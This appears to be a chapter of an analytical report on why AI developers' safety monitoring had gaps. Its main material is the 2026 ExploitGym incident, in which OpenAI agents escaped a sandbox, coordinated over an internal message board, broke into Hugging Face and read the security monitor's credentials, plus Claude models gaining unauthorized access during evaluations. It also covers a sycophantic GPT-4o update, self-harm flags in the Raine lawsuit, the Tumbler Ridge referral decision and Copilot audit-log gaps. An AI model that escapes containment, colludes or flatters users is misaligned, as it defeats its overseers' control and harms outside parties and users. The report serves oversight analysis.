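OpenAI and Anthropic have both described serious gaps in their monitoring, in enough detail to compare the causes. Nearly all the gaps affected work done inside the companies or on their behalf, such as tests of new models, where customer privacy was rarely an obstacle to monitoring. The companies had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Others were missing by mistake or because nobody had extended them to a particular kind of work.

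### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher on the forum LessWrong. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the researcher called one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything an agent saw, wrote and did, including its reasoning. OpenAI also ran several different monitors on each record, some of them older models, in case the newest one missed something or covered for a copy of itself. The monitors had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and to get around restrictions, but had found no real case of sabotage.

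This is the most expensive kind of monitoring, and can at least double the computing a task needs. OpenAI was willing to pay for it on almost all of its coding traffic, so the price of computing can't have ruled out strong monitoring in general.

One reader of the post asked why OpenAI had left out the last 0.1%, which seemed to need only 0.1% more work. OpenAI said this traffic came mainly from custom or local setups and that it was working to close the gap. Monitoring the extra traffic would take very little computing, but connecting an unusual setup to the monitor takes the same engineering time however little traffic it produces. Overhead, mostly in engineering time, is therefore a good explanation for this small gap.

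The figure also covered only coding agents. OpenAI ran many other agents in training and in evaluations, and a monitor that read 99.9% of coding traffic could miss all of them. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described its earlier coverage less precisely, as many of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. The newer wording may only be more cautious, or it may cover a longer period than the March figure.

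### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, inside a sandbox with no internet access. On July 8, some of them reached the internet and began looking for material to help with their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

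Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until July 20, when it matched credentials from an internal investigation with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

That investigation began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The alert came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and about eight days after they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, according to the times in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

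### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had a reasonable motive, unrelated to overhead, for turning off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It wanted to know the most that a model could do, so that it could design suitable safeguards before release. Blocking the model's hacking attempts would lower its score, which could lead the company to underestimate the danger.

The models also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, and without the standing instructions that tell agents in OpenAI's products to stay within bounds. OpenAI uses simpler, more generic instructions when it evaluates research models. The need for an accurate measurement explains part of this too, since a second model that blocks actions could lower the score.

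OpenAI's reasoning monitors already covered most of its coding agents but did not run on these evaluations. Concern about changing the model's score doesn't explain this, because an offline monitor that only alerts staff leaves the score unchanged. OpenAI says it had historically focused this monitoring more on coding agents than on research workloads, but that statement gives no reason for the gap.

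A better explanation may be that OpenAI trusted the sandbox. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says the company ran the models without their usual guardrails because it assumed the models would stay inside. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

Staff who trust the sandbox are likely to see a monitor as a poor investment. Suppose an escape would cost OpenAI $50 million and a monitor would catch half of all escapes in time (both figures are invented). If staff put the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000 a year, the monitor is worth $25,000 a year. If they put it at 1 in 10, the monitor is worth $2.5 million a year. Boeing's reviewers made a similar judgment about the AOA Disagree alert. They saw no urgency in repairing it because they saw no danger for it to prevent.

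### The signals in May and June

Well before July, OpenAI had evidence that its estimate was wrong. During training in May, agents began using a shared internal service to leave notes for one another. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A conventional security tool then raised an alarm on June 27 after detecting suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the message board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

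OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for this decision. The activity may not have looked very alarming in context. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so a responder could easily mistake an attack on the wrong target for part of the exercise. Stopping the run would also have thrown away some work and delayed the results. There is no evidence that the staff weighed those drawbacks, but they had no clear rule requiring them to stop if they were unsure.

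The agents continued their activity for another week and, late on July 4, overloaded the shared service until it failed. This time OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication, though other employees had come across it in late May and again on June 27. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests with the same models, still without a reasoning monitor. If they had known that agents were cooperating and had repeatedly sought internet access, they would have had much more reason to doubt the sandbox.

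The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. A tool had detected the activity and people had investigated it, so this part of the failure was in triage and escalation. More coverage would not have helped if staff had responded to the extra alerts in the same way.

### What the production guardrails would have flagged

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards from its commercial products would have made a difference. Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym as unsafe. But the task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a classifier that looks for hacking should flag an agent that does exactly what the test requires. If nearly every record raises an alarm, staff can't use the alarms to identify which agents have left the test. Switching the classifiers on and letting them block the agents' work would probably have prevented the incident by preventing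 the evaluation itself.

Auto-review is stronger evidence because it judges individual actions. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also found that models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by more than 99% with its production instructions and agent software. A developer could use some of these measures in a capability test without making the model refuse the task. For example, telling an agent which systems it may attack should do little to hide its ability to attack them.

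The reasoning monitor is the most relevant safeguard because it was already in use elsewhere and would not have affected the score. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved this version after the incident to catch the kinds of behavior its investigation had uncovered, so the monitor it had in June might have alerted the team later or missed the activity. An alert would also have stopped the break-in only if the person who received it had ended the run, and the staff on duty on June 27 chose not to end it.

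OpenAI might not have needed to read every record. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks from its earlier results and sent only the records from those tasks to the reasoning monitor. That would have covered 22% of the tasks, though probably a larger share of the text, since agents tend to work longer on problems they can't solve. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the message board, so record length could have been another simple filter.

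### Computing, staff or speed

OpenAI hasn't published what it would have cost to monitor the evaluations. The computing expense would not have been trivial, because some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's commercial products offer, and a monitor has to read all of it. But OpenAI had already accepted that expense for its coding agents. It had also built the monitor, so the remaining work was to connect it to the evaluation system, run it and answer its alerts.

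Staff time seems a more likely obstacle. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. They also said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. A spokesperson replied that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. OpenAI later confirmed in a report that the reasoning monitors had not run on these evaluations. The claim about overworked staff still depends on the anonymous sources.

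The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that employees had warned that monitoring was inadequate and had been told that tests had to proceed quickly. If so, the missing monitor was a known defect, and OpenAI deferred the work because of its schedule. OpenAI's August account emphasizes that the company had historically focused on coding agents, which fits an oversight better. Both explanations can be true, since a company may neglect an area for years and then not make time to fix it when someone raises the problem.

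A tight schedule and expensive computing are different obstacles. An offline monitor doesn't slow a test once it is connected, but connecting it takes time, and so does pausing tests to investigate alerts. A manager in a hurry might refuse to do either even if the computing were free, so a cheaper monitor would not have solved the problem. A monitor that took less work to connect, or that ran by default on every new evaluation, might have.

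OpenAI did accept delays when it thought a problem was serious enough. In July, it withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing. An OpenAI researcher known as roon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, wrote that employees loved the model and that removing it sacrificed "internal acceleration". The pressure to move quickly was probably hardest to resist when, as in June, the danger was still uncertain and the delay would have been immediate.

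### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its Astra models, which are more capable, the rule covers all internal use with tools. OpenAI had not finished implementing these requirements by late August. Some research had resumed under the new controls, and other work was waiting for upgrades.

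The company also now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. In the most severe cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A run like the one in June, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, should now stop unless someone can establish that it is safe.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, during the investigation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. If OpenAI had met both of its new targets, it would have paused the run by 13:03, before the agents read those secrets. An hour is still a long time for fast-moving agents, and OpenAI is working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody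 answers the alert.

OpenAI says these changes have caused significant costs and delays to its research. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and alignment work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. The work included new sandboxes, network restrictions and changes to training, so its cost can't be used to estimate the cost of monitoring alone. But it shows that OpenAI could bear far more disruption than the earlier monitoring would have caused. As with Spectre and Meltdown, a public failure made the company willing to accept much more overhead.

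OpenAI still runs its hacking evaluations without blocking classifiers, for the same reason as before. It now relies on better isolation and on monitors that can alert staff without changing the result.

### Anthropic's feedback platforms

Anthropic's longest known gap was on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to catch requests about biological weapons were off there, as was the logging of their results. About 133 million exchanges went through without this check.

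A wrong setting left the classifiers off, and there is no sign that anyone chose this to save computing power. The gap saved Anthropic some computing, but that can't have been the motive if nobody knew about the gap.

Turning off a classifier's log along with the classifier makes the mistake harder to notice, because a platform with no recorded alarms looks the same as one with no misuse. Anthropic could have found the problem by sending each platform one harmless test message a day that the classifiers were supposed to block, or about 330 messages per platform over the eleven months. This routine test would have needed some engineering but almost no computing. Large AI developers can easily afford it, so failing to run it looks more like an oversight than an attempt to save money.

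Anthropic reviewed these exchanges too late to block a dangerous answer, but The Next Web reported that the review found only 62 high-risk transcripts from outside the company's own tests. That is about one in two million exchanges, which suggests the gap did little harm. The contractors also posed much less risk than the general public, since they were doing paid work under some supervision. The same wrong setting on a public service could have been far more serious.

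### Evaluations that Anthropic only sampled

OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its records for similar incidents. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations. The evaluations ran in an outside company's test environment, which a wrong setting had left connected to the internet. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability.

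Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Such reviews can easily miss a rare failure and can't prevent one. Anthropic also relied on the environment's settings as its main defense, so when a setting was wrong, little else kept the model from reaching the internet.

Anthropic knew that it was sampling, because it had designed the reviews that way. It is less clear whether it knew the danger. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes in the summary of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones. This is close to a decision to defer,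 since Anthropic judged that it could accept the weaknesses for now and would need to fix them later. Within four months, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

The April admission doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic had identified sampled evaluations as a particular danger. Anthropic says its spring security effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Its August 2026 Risk Report covers the offline monitoring of internal coding agents, which received more attention. The most autonomous of those agents also work in sandboxes or under classifiers that can block their actions. Both companies, then, monitored coding agents much better than evaluations.

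Who bears the loss may explain this similarity. Employees use coding agents every day on valuable company systems, so the company would bear most of the loss if a mistake deleted work or exposed secrets. An evaluation seems to put nothing at risk as long as its sandbox holds, and if the sandbox fails, some of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. The vendor's share of the loss, s in the fix-or-defer inequality, is therefore probably smaller for evaluations, although neither company has said that this influenced its priorities.

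#### Was sampling a way to save money?

Overhead may have been part of the reason Anthropic chose to read only a sample. But the company has not said so, and its later search for incidents suggests that the overhead of wider coverage was manageable. In that search, a simple text filter left Claude only about 2% of the transcripts to read. Anthropic could have run a similar filter routinely, but a filter works only if somebody knows what to look for, and before July the company had not been looking for models with unexpected internet access.

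The engineering was also fairly quick. Within about a month of reporting the incidents, Anthropic had built and deployed a classifier that detects when a model in an evaluation tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic briefly paused its internal hacking evaluations while it put this and other measures in place. A month of work would probably have been enough before the incidents too, but it would have had to compete with projects that seemed more urgent.

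Anthropic's classifier acts automatically, while OpenAI's new system still depends on staff to pause a run in most cases. Automatic blocking is faster, but every false alarm ruins a test that may have taken hours. In an evaluation, that loss is minor because the developer can usually run the task again.

Training is harder to monitor in this way. If a classifier stops a model during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the bad behavior. Before using the classifier in training, Anthropic modified it to reduce this risk, and kept some high-risk environments paused until people had reviewed them or a newer version was ready. The risk is a technical reason to leave a monitor out of training, and more money or computing alone can't remove it. It doesn't apply to evaluations, because the model doesn't learn from them.

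Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. When it ran monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model escaping Anthropic's own sandbox to reach unauthorized outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, though without compromising any outside system. As of August 31, Anthropic was still correcting these known defects.

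#### Tests run by outsiders

Evaluations by outside organizations can also go unmonitored because two parties share responsibility for them. The evaluator runs the test environment and can see its network traffic, while the developer runs the model and may have a better monitor, so each could reasonably assume the other was watching. The evaluator may also be a small organization that can't afford constant monitoring, even though it is testing one of the most capable hacking models.

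Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must have a list of the targets and actions the exercise allows, and must alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond them. A monitor with this list should avoid much of the trouble with OpenAI's production classifiers, which would have flagged permitted attacks as well as forbidden ones. Checking actions against the list may also be easier than judging whether they are harmful in general, since the monitor often only has to compare a target's address with a few permitted ones.

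### Google, Meta and xAI

According to GovAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published nothing about their offline monitoring. The OpenAI researcher who gave the 99.9% figure wrote that, to their knowledge, other laboratories' monitoring was worse in resources, coverage and capability. This is an informed opinion, but the researcher works for a competitor and may not know what the other laboratories do in private.

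Comparing companies by the number of failures they have admitted would favor those that haven't looked for any. A developer that has published nothing may have excellent monitoring and prefer to keep the details from attackers or competitors, or it may have no monitoring and therefore few incidents to report. Anthropic did not report its three incidents until OpenAI's disclosure led it to search, so its lack of reports before July would have been misleading.

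Silence from possible victims is slightly more informative. Hugging Face detected and announced its break-in before OpenAI knew the cause, and the victim of a similar attack by another company's agents might have done the same. But a victim can easily miss an intrusion, or notice it and never learn who was responsible. A developer could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many evaluation records it searched, what it searched for and what it found, as Anthropic did. It could do this without revealing how its monitors work.

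### The causes compared

The table lists the gaps at the two companies. "Overhead" includes computing, engineering time and disruption, but not a deadline by itself.

| Gap | Did the company know? | Reason given | Was overhead the reason? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: under 0.1% of internal coding traffic unmonitored in March 2026 | Yes | Custom and local setups | Probably, mainly engineering time | OpenAI said it was working on it |
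| OpenAI and Anthropic: blocking safeguards off in hacking evaluations | Yes, a deliberate choice | To measure models' full ability | No | Still off at OpenAI, with stronger isolation and monitoring; Anthropic's new classifier blocks escapes |
| OpenAI: no reasoning monitor on the ExploitGym evaluations | Yes, if the reported staff warnings are accurate | A historical focus on coding agents; reportedly, tests had to proceed quickly | Perhaps partly, through staff time; computing is a weak explanation | The Hugging Face incident |
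| OpenAI: evaluation continued after the June 27 alert | On-call staff knew of the activity | None for the decision; OpenAI admits weak escalation | No evidence that it was | The July incident and a new rule to pause when in doubt |
| Anthropic: classifiers and their logs off on feedback platforms | Apparently not, for eleven months | A wrong setting | No | Discovery of the error in April 2026 |
| Anthropic: most evaluations checked only by sampling afterwards | Yes, but it may not have seen the danger | The spring security effort missed evaluations | Possibly in the choice to sample, but Anthropic has not said so | OpenAI's disclosure and the incidents Anthropic then found |

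## Detection and logging features in AI products

Customers can leave a product if they dislike its monitoring, while employees have to accept the monitors their employer installs. A safeguard in a product may therefore drive users away even if it takes almost no computing power. It may also flag innocent people or expose private conversations.

### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets software recognize the text later. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a simple watermark, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose which half of the tokens to favor at each step, then slightly raises their probabilities. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens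 contains about 100 of them by chance, and the odds of it containing 130 or more are below 1 in 50,000. But an unmarked text of 20 tokens has about a 13% chance of containing 13 or more, so the method needs fairly long texts.

Adjusting a model's token probabilities takes very little computing. A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 80 billion operations to calculate the probabilities for one token. Adjusting them for 100,000 possible tokens takes a few hundred thousand more, which adds less than 0.001%.

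The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for about two years and had a version that had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). Internal documents rated the watermark 99.9% effective, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. That figure may cover only how often the tool recognized watermarked text, not how often it wrongly flagged human writing.

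A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favored a detection tool by four to one, according to a passage from the Journal that Willison (2024) quotes. But in another OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. If those users use ChatGPT as much as others do and cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by about 3%. Most of the benefit of watermarking would go to teachers, editors and readers, who don't pay OpenAI for it. OpenAI's share of the harm from unmarked text, s in the fix-or-defer inequality, is therefore probably small, while it would bear the whole loss of use.

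OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. *OpenAI delays ChatGPT watermarking system amid internal disagreements* quotes a spokesperson concerned that people could evade the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Simple paraphrasing doesn't remove the watermark, but having another AI model reword the text can. These are real limits, although a watermark would still identify text nobody had tried to disguise. The survey doesn't prove that OpenAI held the tool back to keep its users, but computing costs are a very weak explanation.

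Google released a watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbots in 2024. Its researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million responses, some with the mark and some without, and found no sign that it made the responses worse. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told Axios that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't run at the scale on which people use AI. The watermark therefore had to use little computing power to be released. The test measured whether people liked the responses, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's fear that users would leave if they knew others could detect the mark.

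Google also published the method for other developers to use. Google DeepMind (2024) explains that it works best on longer responses that the model can phrase in many ways. A question with one short, correct answer leaves too few word choices to carry a pattern.

As of 2026, Google's public description of SynthID mentions text watermarks only for the Gemini app and website. Google's public checking tools accept images, video and audio but not text, so the text watermarks are of little use to a teacher. OpenAI's latest known position, which TechSpot reported in August 2024, is that it is still considering its own watermarking method while researching alternatives. Laws that require developers to mark AI output may lead both companies to reconsider.

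### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

Before launching a model update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and safety, had experienced staff talk to the model, and ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the update with those of people using the old version. The automated test results looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

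The launch process had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not part of the process. A test of a few thousand conversations, graded by another model, would have used negligible computing power for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Unclear responsibility explains the omission better than a shortage of computing power does. The researchers could study the problem without having any say over a launch, and the people who approved the launch had no measurement of sycophancy.

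The A/B test was also a poor substitute. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to flatter users would tend to do well in such a test. Users' ratings were favorable, and OpenAI chose to launch despite the vague unease of a few experts.

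The company began to reverse the decision within days, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Launching an update too early is less risky for a developer who can easily reverse it, much as patches reduce the risk of releasing ordinary software early. But a rollback doesn't help a user who has already acted on bad advice.

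OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would publish known limitations with each update. The new tests require some engineering and computing, but the bigger drawback for OpenAI is probably the delay when a popular update fails one.

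### The flagged messages in the Raine lawsuit

Sycophancy went undetected because nobody measured it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company did detect their son's distress and failed to act.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it had the technology to do so and already refused requests for copyrighted text.

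The complaint also alleges that Raine was using ChatGPT far more, which could explain some of the rise in flags. If he sent ten times as many messages, even a monitor that flagged at random would raise about ten times as many flags. The 23 high-confidence flags are stronger evidence of risk. Many people mention suicide once while discussing a novel or the news, but repeated high scores for one person are much less likely to be false alarms. An automatic rule could have checked for such repetition with almost no extra computing, because the messages allegedly already had scores.

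OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This answers the claim that OpenAI did nothing, but suggesting that a user seek help is a weaker response than alerting a person who could intervene.

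#### Long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" of the problem with long conversations, so the defect was known by then, although the statement gives no date for when OpenAI discovered it.

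The complaint argues that OpenAI missed the problem because it tested GPT-4o with single questions. It cites OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not account for the whole drop. Testing a 50-message conversation takes far more computing than testing one question, but still a tiny amount compared with what it takes to run the service.

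#### Reasons not to intervene

Stopping a conversation or alerting someone can harm the user even when the monitor has correctly detected a risk. A person in distress may feel abandoned if the chatbot stops answering, and an unexpected police visit could make matters worse for some people. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. False alarms would also expose the private conversations of people who were in no danger.

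The parents allege a commercial motive. According to the complaint, OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, so it removed a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that it trains its models to respond with empathy and direct people to help. The changed instructions fit either explanation, and a court may take years to decide. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected the number of such suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

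OpenAI has since found responses between doing nothing and calling the police. In September 2025, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. These models use more computing power per answer, so OpenAI accepted a higher running cost once the harm was public. Parents who link their accounts may now receive a warning if the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates that look for danger emerging over time. These measures suggest that privacy limits whom a company can tell and how much it can share, but doesn't prevent it from acting.

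### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for violating its rules on violence, but had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated system detected the school shooting suspect's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI refers a user to the police if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that this account did not meet that threshold, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported soon after the attack (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about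 school shooting suspect*, 2026).

#### Where to set the threshold

Calling the police costs OpenAI almost nothing, so computing and staff time can't explain why it didn't call. But a mistaken call can harm the user. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents many of the victims, quotes OpenAI as saying that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. This concern is legitimate, since many people write violent fiction or express anger they will never act on. However, the people endangered by a missed referral have no relationship with OpenAI and no say in its threshold for making one.

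OpenAI later decided that the threshold had been wrong. O'Leary (2026), its vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had made its criteria more flexible to account for users who might pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, method or time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have re-reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence under the new criteria. The letter doesn't mention any such review. Each new criterion of this kind means that old decisions need to be reviewed, and the most serious cases are easy to find because the company has already banned those users.

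The attacker had also opened a second account. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who returned, but found the account only after the attacker's name became public. Better detection might have led to another ban, but would have helped the police only if OpenAI had also reported what it found.

#### Who made the decision

In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 new lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and that public relations and politics played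 no part.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI deferred action to protect its reputation, as alleged. If Kwon is right, its staff instead made a difficult judgment about privacy and danger under a rule that turned out to be too strict. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it gave information about both accounts to the police.

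DW reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a process in which trained staff assess flagged accounts, and a smaller number of serious cases are investigated further with help from mental health experts. The company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without knowing how many accounts it reviewed and how many referrals led the police to a real threat, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too high or too low. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to start publishing a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could supply some of those figures.

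Staffing may matter more for other accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. A looser threshold for referrals would give such a team more cases to investigate in depth.

### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarize a company's files. When it uses a file to answer an employee, the company's audit log should record that it used the file, so that investigators can find out who saw what. In 2025, the log sometimes left out the file.

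Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed the fault on July 4 and reported it to Microsoft immediately. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot's behavior had started to change by July 10. On August 2, Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18. His article appeared on August 19. Three days later, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described an independent check in which the log listed the files correctly.

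Six weeks is fairly quick, but Microsoft may have known about the fault for much longer. After publishing, Korman learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. If Microsoft understood that report, it left a known defect in the log for about a year. Computing demands are an unlikely cause of the delay, because Copilot already had to identify a file to read it, and adding the file's name to an existing log entry takes almost no storage or processor time. Microsoft includes records of Copilot's activity in its standard audit service, so it wasn't withholding them to sell a more expensive license, as it had with the email logs before the Storm-0558 intrusion.

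Microsoft also decided not to tell customers. It classified the fault as "important" rather than "critical" and told Korman that it would not assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, because customers didn't need to install anything. This reasoning only works if the repair undoes the fault's effects, and this one couldn't restore entries that the log had already missed. Without a notice, a hospital or bank that relied on its old logs had no way of knowing that they might be incomplete. A notice would have been easy to send, though it might have led to difficult questions from regulated customers. Boeing had similarly left airlines unaware that their AOA Disagree alert didn't work.

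#### A regression in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's experience with another product, Copilot Studio, shows that engineering can be an obstacle even when computing isn't. Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents. In late August 2025, the security company Datadog found that the product didn't record four kinds of change to an agent, including changes to its sign-in settings and to the logging of its conversations. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog reported the gap on September 2, and Microsoft had repaired it by October 5.

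By November 13, two of the four kinds of entry were missing again, at least some of the time. Microsoft planned another repair for January 15, but the entries remained unreliable, and on March 2, 2026, it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. An intermittent fault can take engineers a long time to find, so the inequality would predict some delay. Datadog sells tools that read these logs, so it has both a commercial interest in the subject and a reason to notice missing entries. Korman, too, found the Copilot fault while testing a product that depended on the log. Most customers look at an audit log only after something has gone wrong, so a vendor that doesn't test its own logs may not hear about a gap for months.

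### How often computing cost decided the matter

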